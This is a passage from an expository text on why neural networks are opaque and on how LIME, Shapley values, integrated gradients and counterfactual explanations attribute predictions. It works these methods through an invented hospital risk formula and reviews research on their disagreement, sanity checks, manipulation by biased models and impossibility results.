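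The third property is sensitivity to the data, including their order. In *curriculum learning*, a network sees easy examples before hard ones. Bengio and colleagues trained a network first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether they used this curriculum and when they switched to the harder shapes. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the change. Stein and Raidl report that this flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang designed the alteration to do damage, so a random change would presumably have much less effect. But their experiment shows that people can't always tell how training will turn out by looking at the data.

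### Whether some of this opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are essential to how networks learn. A network that did not respond to its training data could not learn from them, and gradient descent consists of feedback between the weights and the loss. Removing or weakening the properties would fundamentally change the method. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible and does not result from limited access or limited human cognition. They suspect that trying to reduce opacity might be "a pipe dream", except by building interpretable models from the outset.

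The argument supports the cautious version of this conclusion better than the strong one. Sensitivity to data is clearly indispensable, but sensitivity to initial weights may not be. Glorot and Bengio explained one effect of this sensitivity when they traced slow training to saturation, and their explanation gave engineers a reason to prefer some ways of setting those weights to others. The claim about limited minds is also doubtful, because pragmatic understanding is defined by what researchers can anticipate, and a mind that could run the whole calculation instantly might find nothing surprising in it.

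Stein and Raidl also mention that researchers might find laws for broad features of training, such as its speed, even if they cannot follow the path of each weight. Biologists can similarly describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together, although nobody can follow every hunt and every birth. If such laws exist for training, the irreducible details may be the ones engineers need least.

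### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Training-data influence methods are meant to reduce training-opacity for one prediction at a time by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. For Anna, the result would be a list of past borrowers whose records pushed her score up or down. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the network and see how the score changes, but doing this for every record would take 60,000 training runs. Koh and Liang's influence functions avoid retraining by using the slope and curvature of the loss around the final weights to estimate the effect of removing an example.

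The results are often unstable because of how training works. How much an example changes the weights depends on how wrong the network is about it at that moment. Two networks will therefore learn from different examples if they start with different random weights or see the data in a different order. If the company trained its network again, Anna might get nearly the same score but a different list of borrowers. The first list could still be correct for the network used to refuse her, but it would not explain how the bank's records lead in general to a score like hers.

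## How methods explain a single prediction

Most methods for explaining a single prediction relate the finished model's output to the features of the input, without considering the training data. The best known are LIME, Shapley values, gradient methods and counterfactual explanations. Anna's network is too large for anyone to check these methods' results by hand, but this is possible with a much smaller model.

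### An invented risk model

Suppose a hospital uses the following invented formula to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die:

risk = 0.05 + 0.20A + 0.30O + 0.10AO − 0.04S

A is 1 for patients over 65, O is 1 for patients with low blood oxygen, and S is 1 for patients with asthma. Otherwise they are 0. It may seem odd that asthma lowers the risk, but a real pneumonia model learned a similar pattern. The formula gives eight possible results:

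| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither over 65 nor low oxygen | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Over 65 only | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Low oxygen only | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Over 65 and low oxygen | 0.65 | 0.61 |

One patient has all three features and therefore a risk of 0.61, which is 0.56 higher than the risk for someone with none of them. The formula is short enough to understand without a special method, so readers can compare each explanation with the model itself.

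The interaction term, 0.10AO, adds 0.10 only when a patient is over 65 and has low oxygen. The formula doesn't determine how much of this 0.10 to credit to age and how much to oxygen. The methods differ mainly in how they assign it.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to one particular input, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple model to the area around the input and use it as the explanation. They need only the original model's outputs, so LIME works with any kind of model. It has four steps:

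1. Describe the input in parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Create variations of the input by removing some of these parts at random, and record the model's prediction for each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original input.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

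In the last step, the computer looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is a variation, and z′ is the same variation written with a one for each part that is present and a zero for each part that is absent. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of features in the explanation. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between z and the original input x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

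The invented model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to pick variations at random. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = 0.025 + 0.25A + 0.35O − 0.04S

LIME divides the interaction equally between age and oxygen. No linear formula can reproduce an interaction exactly, so LIME's formula gives the patient a risk of 0.585 instead of 0.61.

Weighting the variations unequally changes the coefficients. Suppose D² is the number of features that differ from the patient's. With σ = 1, a variation has a weight of 0.37 if it differs in one feature and 0.05 if it differs in all three. The coefficients for age and oxygen rise to about 0.27 and 0.37. With σ = 0.5, they are almost exactly 0.30 and 0.40, because nearly all the weight is on the patient and on variations that differ in just one feature. Removing either age or oxygen alone removes the whole interaction,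 so each of their coefficients now includes all of it.

These results describe the model's behaviour over areas of different sizes, which the user chooses by setting σ, so none of them is a mistake. The explanation also depends on the limit on the number of features. If the hospital allowed only two, asthma would disappear from the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how LIME can expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

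In another demonstration, they deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in the snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although there was no comparison group and some students may have noticed the snow simply because they looked at the pictures again.

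LIME can describe a model only in terms of the parts the user has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent patches could explain the label.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. They add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each feature changes the prediction.

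For the invented model, the calculation starts with a patient who has none of the three features. Adding age raises the risk by 0.20 if oxygen has not yet been added and by 0.30 if it has. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders of adding the features, so age gets the average, 0.25. Oxygen likewise adds 0.30 or 0.40, so it gets 0.35. Asthma always lowers the risk by 0.04, so it gets −0.04. The three values sum to 0.56, the difference in predicted risk between a patient with all three features and one with none.

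The general formula for feature i, when there are n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(T with i) − f(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of the other features, and |T| is the number of features in T. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For age, T can be the empty set (with a share of 1/3), asthma (1/6), oxygen (1/6), or both (1/3), so the sum is 0.20/3 + 0.20/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.25.

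Several researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one score for each feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

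- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the model's prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

The LIME explanation with equal weights fails the first condition because it adds up to 0.585 instead of 0.61. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights and no complexity penalty. These weights are infinite for the full input and for the input with everything removed, so the fit must be exact at both. For the invented model, the result is 0.05 + 0.25A + 0.35O − 0.04S.

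The Shapley explanation differs from the equal-weight LIME explanation only in its constant, but the two methods would differ more on some other models. If the formula had a term that applied only to patients with all three features, each feature would receive a third of that term under Shapley values and a quarter under equal-weight LIME.

The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot make a prediction when information is missing. In the calculation above, "absent" meant zero, so it compared the patient with a younger one who had normal oxygen and no asthma. SHAP instead starts from the model's average prediction and measures how that average changes as each fact about the patient becomes known.

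Suppose that 40% of the hospital's patients are over 65, 20% have low oxygen and 10% have asthma, and that these features are independent of each other. The average risk is then 0.194, and the SHAP values are 0.156 for age, 0.296 for oxygen and −0.036 for asthma. They sum to 0.416, the difference between the average risk and this patient's risk of 0.61. Oxygen now counts 1.9 times as much as age, compared with 1.4 times before, because low oxygen is rarer than being over 65 and so does more to distinguish this patient from the average one.

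The values change again if the features are not independent. If low oxygen is more common in older patients, learning that a patient is over 65 makes low oxygen more likely. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, age then gets some of the credit for the expected effect of oxygen. Users often assume independence to simplify the calculation, and age then gets none of that credit.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. There are eight for the hospital's model but about 1.1 trillion for the 40 facts in Anna's application. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample of the sets or use shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

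### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods calculate how the model's output responds to a small change in each input. The calculation resembles the one in gradient descent, but the weights stay fixed. It usually requires access to the weights, whereas LIME and the sampling version of SHAP need only the model's outputs.

In the invented model, the slope for age is 0.20 + 0.10O, which is 0.30 for this patient because their oxygen is low. The slopes for oxygen and asthma are 0.40 and −0.04. A simple gradient explanation multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which is 1 for all three. The results sum to 0.66, which is 0.10 more than the difference they should explain, because the interaction is counted in full for both age and oxygen.

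The gradient method has a more serious problem when the output levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

To avoid this, Sundararajan and colleagues follow the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and average the slopes along the way. They call the result integrated gradients:

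IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope as α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct difference of 1.

With a baseline of all zeros, each of the patient's features has the value α at a given point on the line. The slope for age is then 0.20 + 0.10α, which averages 0.25. Oxygen gets 0.35 and asthma −0.04, the same as their Shapley values with this baseline. Integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

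Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the entire output of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values credit half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" favors integrated gradients partly because 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough. It also suggests that the mixtures of input and baseline used for Shapley values may look nothing like the training data. However, the points that integrated gradients uses, on the line from the baseline to the input, can be just as unnatural. In the invented model, the halfway point assigns a value of one half to the yes-or-no input for being over 65, which no real patient could have.

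They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain reasonable conditions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) responded in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* with four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of methods.

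No such proof establishes which baseline users should choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for image networks. A black pixel then gets a score of zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the network relied on its being black. Likewise, with the hospital's all-zero baseline, the method would never attribute a patient's low risk to being young.

Integrated gradients can reveal faults in a model's design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a certain target, and found that some atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and pairs of atoms.

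One of their conditions is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, however differently they work inside. This is sensible if the aim is to measure each feature's influence. But it means that the scores cannot show which of two such networks' algorithms is in use, so they do not provide functional transparency in Creel's sense.

### Counterfactual explanations

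A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused their loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions to help them understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires knowing how the model works internally.

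To find a counterfactual, they search for an input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the actual input x. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. It resembles training, except that it adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed.

Suppose the hospital admits patients whose risk is at least 0.5. The patient's risk is 0.61, so the hospital admits them. Without low oxygen, the risk would be 0.21, and if the patient were 65 or younger, it would be 0.31. In either case, the hospital would send them home. Without asthma, the risk would be 0.65, and the hospital would still admit them.

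Both successful changes involve a single feature, so the hospital must decide which is closer to the patient. One reason to report oxygen could be that it can change in a day, while a patient's age can't be reduced. If the purpose is to find errors in the patient's record, both are useful. For such reasons, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals.

The choice of distance measure can greatly affect which changes the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. Their first distance measure produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1 for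 race, the search produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6.

Their preferred measure adds up the changes in all features, dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This favours explanations that change only a few features. For the three white students, the explanations changed only the exam score. For the two black students, they also changed race to white, showing that the network's predictions depended on race.

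They measure typical variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. For a yes-or-no feature, this is zero whenever more than half of the people have the same value. Dividing by zero is impossible, so the hospital would have to set its own distances.

A feature can affect a prediction without appearing in any counterfactual. Asthma does not appear in the hospital's explanations, although it lowers the patient's predicted risk by 0.04. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Whether a feature appears also depends on the threshold. If the hospital admitted patients only at 0.63 or above, it would send this patient home, and removing asthma alone would reverse that decision.

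Counterfactuals are harder to use for images. Researchers had already developed similar searches to find tiny, often barely visible changes that make a network mislabel a picture. Such a change reverses the decision but explains little, and Wachter and colleagues think the altered picture probably falls just outside the range of real images.

They also don't describe causes in the world. The statement about low oxygen describes what the formula would return for a different patient, so giving this patient oxygen might not reduce their chance of dying from 61% to 21%.

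### Different questions and choices

The four methods give different results partly because they are used to answer different questions. The figures below use the all-zero baseline and the admission threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Question it answers | Result for the patient | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which simple formula best matches the model around this input? | Age 0.25 to 0.30, oxygen 0.35 to 0.40, asthma −0.04 | Parts of the input, distance, width σ, number of features |
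| Shapley values | How much does each feature add on average, over all orders? | Age 0.25, oxygen 0.35, asthma −0.04 | Baseline or reference population, treatment of related features |
| Gradient | How would the output respond to a tiny change in each feature? | Age 0.30, oxygen 0.40, asthma −0.04 | Whether to multiply by the feature's value |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each feature add along a straight line from the baseline? | Age 0.25, oxygen 0.35, asthma −0.04 | Baseline, number of steps |
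| Counterfactual | What small change would reverse the decision? | Normal oxygen, or not being over 65 | Target output, distance, which features may change |

A user who reports only the final numbers hides these choices. "Age contributed 0.25" and "age contributed 0.30" are both correct descriptions of the same formula, though they sound like conflicting claims about the patient.

Users may not notice some of the choices built into their software. Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Machine Learning* that two programs for finding counterfactuals may use different objectives and so give quite different answers.

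### Which methods people use

SHAP seems to be the most widely used of these methods. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those using AI also used some explanation method. Shapley values (64%) came second to general rankings of feature importance (72%). *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found SHAP in 17 studies. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight regions of an image, came next with seven.

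*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports an even larger share in science, where 39 of the 56 papers using XAI used SHAP. This share is probably too high, because the search terms included "SHAP" but no other method's name.

LIME and counterfactuals also remain in use. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists both among the common methods, along with SHAP and two methods that describe a model as a whole. Most other methods get little attention. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) counted more than 100 algorithms in 30 surveys, but about 82% of them appeared in fewer than five surveys.

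A method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. Bueff and colleagues observe that data scientists often don't know the alternatives or how they differ, so they use industry standards such as SHAP. Regulators are also cautious. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance from an international association of insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could use complex AI on condition that they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limitations.

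### Large language models

These methods are harder to apply to large language models. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate prediction, so a 300-token answer involves 300 predictions, each of which may depend on thousands of earlier tokens. Calculating exact Shapley values would require a prediction for every possible subset of those tokens, so researchers can only estimate the values. Deleting words also tends to leave text that no one would write.

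Researchers can still calculate integrated gradients for each token in a language model's answer. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for an earlier network that translated English into German, and found that "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps per explanation because the network was highly nonlinear. At 300 steps, explaining each token of a 300-token answer separately would take 90,000 gradient calculations. People who can use a model only through a company's website can't calculate these gradients, because they have no access to the weights.

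Another approach uses attention, the mechanism by which these models determine how strongly to draw on each earlier token. According to *WebXAII* (2025), traditional methods have struggled to explain attention-based models meaningfully, so researchers combine the attention weights from many layers into a single explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that attention is an incomplete explanation, because one token can also influence another in other ways. They were discussing an older type of network, but current models have a related problem. In the later layers, the numbers stored for each token already contain information from many others, so a high attention weight does not point to a single word.

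Counterfactual explanations don't require access to the model's weights. If a bank used a language model to assess applications, Anna could change one sentence in her application and see whether the answer changed. She would have to repeat the test several times, because language models often choose tokens partly at random and may give different answers to the same application.

She could also ask the model for its reasons. It would probably write a fluent explanation, but it would produce that text the same way it produces any other, and the reasons might not match the computation behind its original answer.

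## Whether these explanations are true to the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Anyone who understood a network as large as Anna's well enough to check this directly would have little need for an explanation. Researchers therefore test explanation methods indirectly, for example by comparing several methods on one prediction, or by damaging a model to see whether its explanations change.

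### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They worried when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave one feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing the same loan in another.

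Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or sign. The LIME, Shapley and gradient explanations of the hospital's patient agree perfectly by all six measures, because each ranks oxygen first, age second and asthma last, and gives only asthma a negative score.

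Models trained on real data gave much worse results. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a neural network that used seven features to classify criminal defendants as high or low risk. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, the scores that LIME and SHAP gave to patches had a correlation of 0.90. But the scores that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for several noisy copies of an image, gave to single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

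Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, since they measure different things. In these experiments, methods that compute similar quantities, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, tended to agree. But users want one answer and have no good way to choose. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners, in 86% of responses the participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

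*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an explanation method scores highest. In one test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the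 correct labels. They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for images of handwritten digits and clothing.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation did not pass. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Such maps would not help a developer find a fault in the weights.

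With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost any relation to the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had random weights. The outline remained because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets nine times the score of a pixel of brightness 0.1 even if their average slopes are equal, so the scores partly reproduce the image.

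Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. People who see a bird's outline in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline, but an untrained network would produce much the same map.

Failing the test may be only weak evidence against a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, since one that printed the network's weights in a random pattern would pass but explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the test to a new image classifier, found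 that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as evidence that they show what the model uses, although the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Hiding a biased model

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP can give misleading accounts of a biased model. Both methods are vulnerable because they test a model on artificial inputs. Suppose Anna's bank wanted to conceal that it refuses people from certain districts. It could use a model that relies on the district for realistic applications but on income for the odd combinations of facts that explanation methods generate. The scores would then mostly reflect the model's use of income.

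A score of zero for race or gender therefore doesn't prove that the model is fair. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, list treating it as proof among the common misreadings of explanations. They recommend measuring fairness directly, since statistics for doing so already exist. This trick would also be less likely to fool a regulator who compared refusal rates among the bank's real applicants.

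### What a score cannot reveal

Scores can mislead even when nobody intends them to. People often want to learn from a score whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise or lower the prediction, or whether the feature matters at all near the actual input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods cannot guarantee better answers to these questions than guessing.

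Their main theorem covers methods that are linear as well as complete (the scores add up to the difference from the baseline prediction). A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires three things of the model and the data:

- The feature can vary over a range around its actual value.
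- The baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line segments outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The theorem does not apply to the hospital's formula, because its yes-or-no features do not meet the first condition.

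A simple example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two models estimate an applicant's chance of getting a loan from income alone. Both return 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's income of 30,000 euros. In the first model, the chance rises steadily with income, while in the second it climbs to 0.7 at 25,000 euros and then falls. Completeness requires the attribution method to give income a score of 0.4 for both models, even though a small pay rise would increase the applicant's chance under the first and reduce it under the second.

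The same construction works for any score and any local behaviour. One can fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then change it further away until the difference from the baseline equals the desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

Suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the score whether the model is rising or falling, and the rule gives "falling" with probability h when the score is 0.4. The user is right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising one with probability 1 − h. These sum to 1, so across the two models the rule is no more accurate on average than tossing a coin.

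This guarantee concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients still came close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did clearly better than chance on images. In a separate calculation for a very simple family of curves, a complete and linear score had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

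The score of 0.4 correctly gives the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as advice about a pay rise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar inference in medicine, where researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model repeatedly instead, for instance with a slightly higher income. This is easy for one feature, but the number of queries grows quickly for combinations of features.

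*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different limit. It concludes that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" presumably means that it ranks every pair of features. Equally accurate models may rely on different features, such as income in one version of Anna's network and her address in another. A ranking that is faithful to each version would then have to change between them, so it would not be stable.

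A computer has checked the proof, so a logical error is unlikely, but the check does not show how often real models differ in this way. The result matters most to scientists who hope to learn about borrowers in general from a ranking. Anna does not need stability, because only one network refused her.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation could still be useless, so researchers also need to test whether people make better decisions with it than without it. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier became much more suspicious of a bad model, but other studies that Krishna and colleagues review are less encouraging. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misunderstood interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make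 people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

The second of these results is a reason not to treat faithfulness as the only goal. People who can read a model directly have a perfectly faithful account of it, but the extra detail may distract them from an obviously wrong prediction.

The husky experiment may also have been unusually easy, because snow is visible in a picture and is obviously a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. Bordt and colleagues, citing later experiments by Adebayo and others, warn against assuming that explanations reliably expose such accidental cues. The audits of the XAI literature found that few papers test their methods with people, so there is still little evidence that explanations improve real decisions.

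### The rationalisation objection

Some critics think that these test results point to a deeper fault. Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations, plausible stories that need not have anything to do with the actual reasons for a prediction. In their view, such stories give people only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the argument in three premises:

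1. The explanation is a model that does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes makes different predictions.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

The objection applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which build a second model. A gradient is a property of the original model, and a correct counterfactual is a true statement about what the original model would return. People can misread both, but neither is a substitute model that works differently.

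Fleisher accepts the first two premises for LIME but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in both ways. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Biologists have used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry companions. These false assumptions remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

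Fleisher thinks LIME's inaccuracies have the same three benefits as these idealisations. They simplify the explanation, since people can follow a short linear formula but not a network. They indicate what makes no important difference, as when LIME greys out the background of a photograph. They also focus attention on one pattern, the effect of small changes to the input, which are often the changes a person could make.

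### When an omission misleads

The comparison works only if readers know roughly what the explanation leaves out. Physicists know that the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules. They also know when the law fails, and they can check it against the more accurate van der Waals equation. Someone reading a LIME chart of Anna's refusal usually can't tell whether a fact missing from the chart had no influence on the decision, had a little, or has a large influence on decisions about applicants unlike her. Reporting how well LIME's formula fits the network would help, but a good overall fit doesn't identify what is missing.

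Whether an omission does harm also depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the hospital limits LIME to two features, and the explanation leaves out asthma. A doctor who wants to know why the patient's risk is so high loses almost nothing, because asthma changes that risk by only 0.04. An inspector who wants to know whether the model has learned anything dangerous loses the most important fact, that the model treats asthma as a reason for lower risk. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change the reader's answer and nothing in the explanation shows that it was left out.

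Scientists also rarely have to worry that what they are modelling was designed to deceive them, but a company could build a credit model that fits its explanation when tested and departs from it elsewhere. Fleisher concedes that there is reason to doubt many current explanations, because the methods disagree with one another and can be manipulated. He wants people to judge explanations as they would scientific models, by how well they predict and how well the evidence supports them. He also holds that the reason given to a rejected applicant must be the one that drove the decision, a standard many idealisations could not meet.

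His reply therefore refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also noticed that these explanations resemble scientific models, but concluded that most such methods are doubtful and that counterfactuals are a better choice.

### Brevity against faithfulness

Søgaard describes the choice of what to leave out as a problem of summarising. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* omits a great deal, and a half-page summary has to omit more. For a model f and an explanation g, the aim is to minimise

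loss(f, g) + λ · size(g)

The loss measures how far the explanation departs from the model, and λ sets the penalty for each additional part. LIME's objective has this form. Engineers use the same kind of penalty to keep a model simple during training, where the loss measures how far the model departs from the data.

The hospital's formula shows how the balance shifts. For each size, the table gives the best formula that uses only terms from the original. The size is the number of terms, not counting the constant, and the loss is the mean squared error over the eight possible patients.

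| Explanation | Size | Loss | Total if λ = 0.0001 | Total if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full formula | 4 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| 0.03 + 0.20A + 0.30O + 0.10AO | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.0034 |
| 0.005 + 0.25A + 0.35O | 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| 0.197 + 0.433AO | 1 | 0.0121 | 0.0122 | 0.0131 |

With the lower complexity penalty, the full formula has the smallest total. With the higher one, the best explanation mentions only age and oxygen. Asthma is dropped first because it has the smallest effect on the numbers, although the inspector needs it most. The loss would have to give more weight to errors that matter for the reader's purpose, and someone would have to identify those errors in advance.

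An explanation can be shorter than the model without being less faithful to it. GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network, for example, implements a simple plan that ordinary code can reproduce. Shortening reduces faithfulness only when no shorter exact description exists or nobody can find one, which is probably the usual situation for large trained networks. Søgaard notes that engineers can often remove 19 out of 20 parameters with only a small loss of accuracy, but for a network with a million parameters this still leaves 50,000, far too many to read.

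### Explanations as statistics

Bordt and colleagues think much of the confusion would clear up if researchers treated post-hoc explanations as applied statistics. A mean reduces a large set of data to one number, and a SHAP or LIME explanation similarly reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers, for a particular input and data distribution. People ask what a mean measures and what they can infer from it, and don't object that it is a rationalisation of the data.

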